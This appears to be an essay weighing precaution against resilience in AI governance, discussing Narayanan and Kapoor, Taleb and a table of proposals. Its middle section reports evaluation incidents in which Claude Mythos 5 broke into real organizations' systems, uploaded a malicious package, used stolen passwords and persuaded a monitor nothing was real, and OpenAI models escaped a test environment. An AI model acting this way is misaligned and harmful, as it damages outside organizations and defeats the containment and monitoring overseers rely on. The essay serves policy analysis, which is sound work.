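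These cases show that people often exaggerate the dangers of new technologies. They are weaker evidence about AI, because bomb recipes and encryption did not threaten everyone at once, and mistakes in either direction could be corrected. Supporters of precaution can also require that a threat be realistic, as Gardiner does, to exclude Pascal's mugger. The estimates of AI risk come from many people who work on AI, and even the more skeptical group in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate well above zero. These estimates are enough to make the threat realistic, though they don't determine which restrictions to adopt.

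Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or prevent researchers from moving abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor want a stronger justification for an intervention the more of these three things it does: restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal democratic process.

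The third feature is a good reason for suspicion in any field. The first is a problem because there may be no evidence that a catastrophe can happen until one does. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this by saying that precaution is sometimes warranted. The second feature fits misuse, where a criminal does the harm and the company only built the tool. It doesn't fit a system that does harm without anyone telling it to, because the developer is then most directly responsible.

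People can also support precaution without putting extinction first. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) recommends applying the precautionary principle to AI but objects to letting possible extreme risks dominate the discussion. The American Enterprise Institute (2024) rejects precautionary frameworks for systems like ChatGPT and prefers rules for particular applications. Such rules work well for a medical chatbot but less well for a model with thousands of uses, because nobody can list them all beforehand.

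### Resilience and "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change society as earlier general-purpose technologies did, slowly enough for people and institutions to adapt. When probabilities are unknown, they want policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. They reject both cost-benefit analysis based on invented probabilities and restrictions based on the worst case.

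They call this approach resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that there is less of it and people recover faster. They divide the policies into four groups. The first three should help whatever happens with AI:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building knowledge and skill, for example by funding research on risks and hiring technical experts in government
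- preparing defenses, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers

The fourth group of policies includes releasing open models and encouraging competition. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these policies might make it harder to control a superintelligent AI, but still recommend pursuing them cautiously for now.

Their 2026 essay applies this to particular dangers. Software companies responded to computer worms by paying people to report flaws, improving operating systems and testing software automatically, rather than by restricting access to the internet. Governments can guard against biological attacks by requiring better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

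This is close to what Taleb recommends. A hospital that can keep working without its computers doesn't need to forecast the next cyberattack, just as the homeowner who checks her insurer beforehand doesn't need to forecast the next flood. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns against "the false comfort of prediction", a phrase that would fit in *The Black Swan*. Both sides of the dispute over AI therefore want to limit exposure, but they disagree about whether to limit the AI systems themselves or the damage those systems can do to everything else.

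The obvious gap in resilience is that nobody recovers from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor respond partly by classifying catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, as a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could tell us whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question.

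The distinction is useful for planning research, but it doesn't make a speculative risk small. Someone who is 95 percent sure that the risk from AI is zero, and thinks it would otherwise be 3 percent, should still use 0.15 percent in a calculation made today. She has a good reason to wait for more evidence only if it will arrive before the danger does. The astronomers had seven years and knew the date, but nobody knows the date for AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years, and will become capable enough to make the normal-technology forecasts irrelevant.

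Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a judgment of probability when they recommend the fourth group of policies. Open models are a good idea if superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon but could be a terrible one if it is likely to, so no policy on them is safe under every assumption.

They are also confident because organizations try out new systems where little is at stake before trusting them with more. A system that misunderstood its instructions in dangerous ways would fail these early tests. This is reassuring only if the tests themselves are harmless.

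### A limit that failed

AI companies regularly test whether new models can break into computer systems. Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards it adds to its released models, to learn what the underlying model can do. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testing this way is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

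Some of the tests were not contained. In each one, Anthropic asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had given the model access, but neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests knew. By September 2026, Anthropic had found four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems. The one that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had installed it. The model then used stolen passwords to enter a security company's database.

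The earliest incident dates from January, but nobody discovered any of the incidents until late July. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. The first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed one of the four incidents. A limit can thus be broken for months while the record shows no failures, because the people who rely on it have no reason to look.

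Anthropic's protections depended on one another. It had left off its usual safeguards because it trusted the isolation, and it later found that those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. The models' training was another protection, but the false statement that there was no internet access weakened it by encouraging the models to treat real companies as part of the exercise. One mistake weakened several protections at once, much as the fall in house prices hurt both mortgages and their insurers.

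In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mostly on this mistake. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault. Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that its surroundings were real. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model again took unauthorized actions.

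Someone could have prevented these incidents by checking whether the test machines could reach the internet, without knowing the probability of an AI catastrophe. Anthropic lists this check among those that it and its partner should have made. This supports Taleb's view that people can learn more about their own position than about rare events. OpenAI's case is less encouraging, because its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw that an ordinary check of the settings would not have found. How well a test environment limits exposure also depends on the model's abilities, which the test was supposed to measure.

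The incidents also weaken the assurance that early, harmless tests will expose dangerous systems. These tests were early but harmed outsiders, and Anthropic says its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehavior this serious. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly answer that the damage was limited and the company found and fixed the problem, which is how resilience should work. Nor are the incidents evidence that extinction is likely. But the company could learn from them only because the losses were small.

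### Which policies need a probability

Some proposals for governing AI require at least a rough estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Others require a threshold, such as a test score at which a developer must add safeguards, and a few require neither.

| Proposal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Basic resilience | Neither |
| Audits that inspect and report | Neither |
| Audits that can stop a release | A threshold |
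| Staged release and if-then commitments | A threshold |
| Encouraging open models | A rough probability |
| A lasting ban on the most capable systems | A rough probability |

Basic resilience is worth having because societies face cyberattacks and epidemics anyway. A government doesn't need to know the risk from AI to want hospitals to keep backup systems, though it would need some idea of that risk if it wanted to spend a tenth of its budget on resilience against AI. But resilience cannot replace every other measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* says that it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks", meaning dangers that developers could remove before anyone else has to cope with them.

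Required audits are easy to justify when auditors only inspect and report, because the audits cost little compared with the systems and produce evidence that no one has yet. An auditor could have asked Anthropic to prove that its test machines were offline. If the auditor can also stop a release, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to check such decisions when developers make them.

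Staged release means giving a new model to a few users before everyone else. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the US government's request, first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time to assess its abilities, then released it to the public on July 9. A decision like this depends on what the model can do, and if waiting proves to be a mistake, the only harm is the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose most restrictions, consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure, because it can give defenders time to prepare. Staging matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall one after its release.

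A lasting ban is much harder to justify. Sunstein's break-even analysis can't settle whether one is warranted, because AI's possible harms include extinction and its possible benefits run to trillions of dollars. Supporters of a ban could avoid estimating the risk by requiring developers to prove near-certain safety, but they would still have to explain why giving up the benefits was better than accepting the risk. They would also have to estimate how much of the risk the ban would remove, since other countries might not enforce it. Even the superforecasters' estimate might justify a ban that removed nearly all of the risk, but if the ban removed only a small part, the choice could depend on whether the risk is closer to 0.4 percent or 10 percent.
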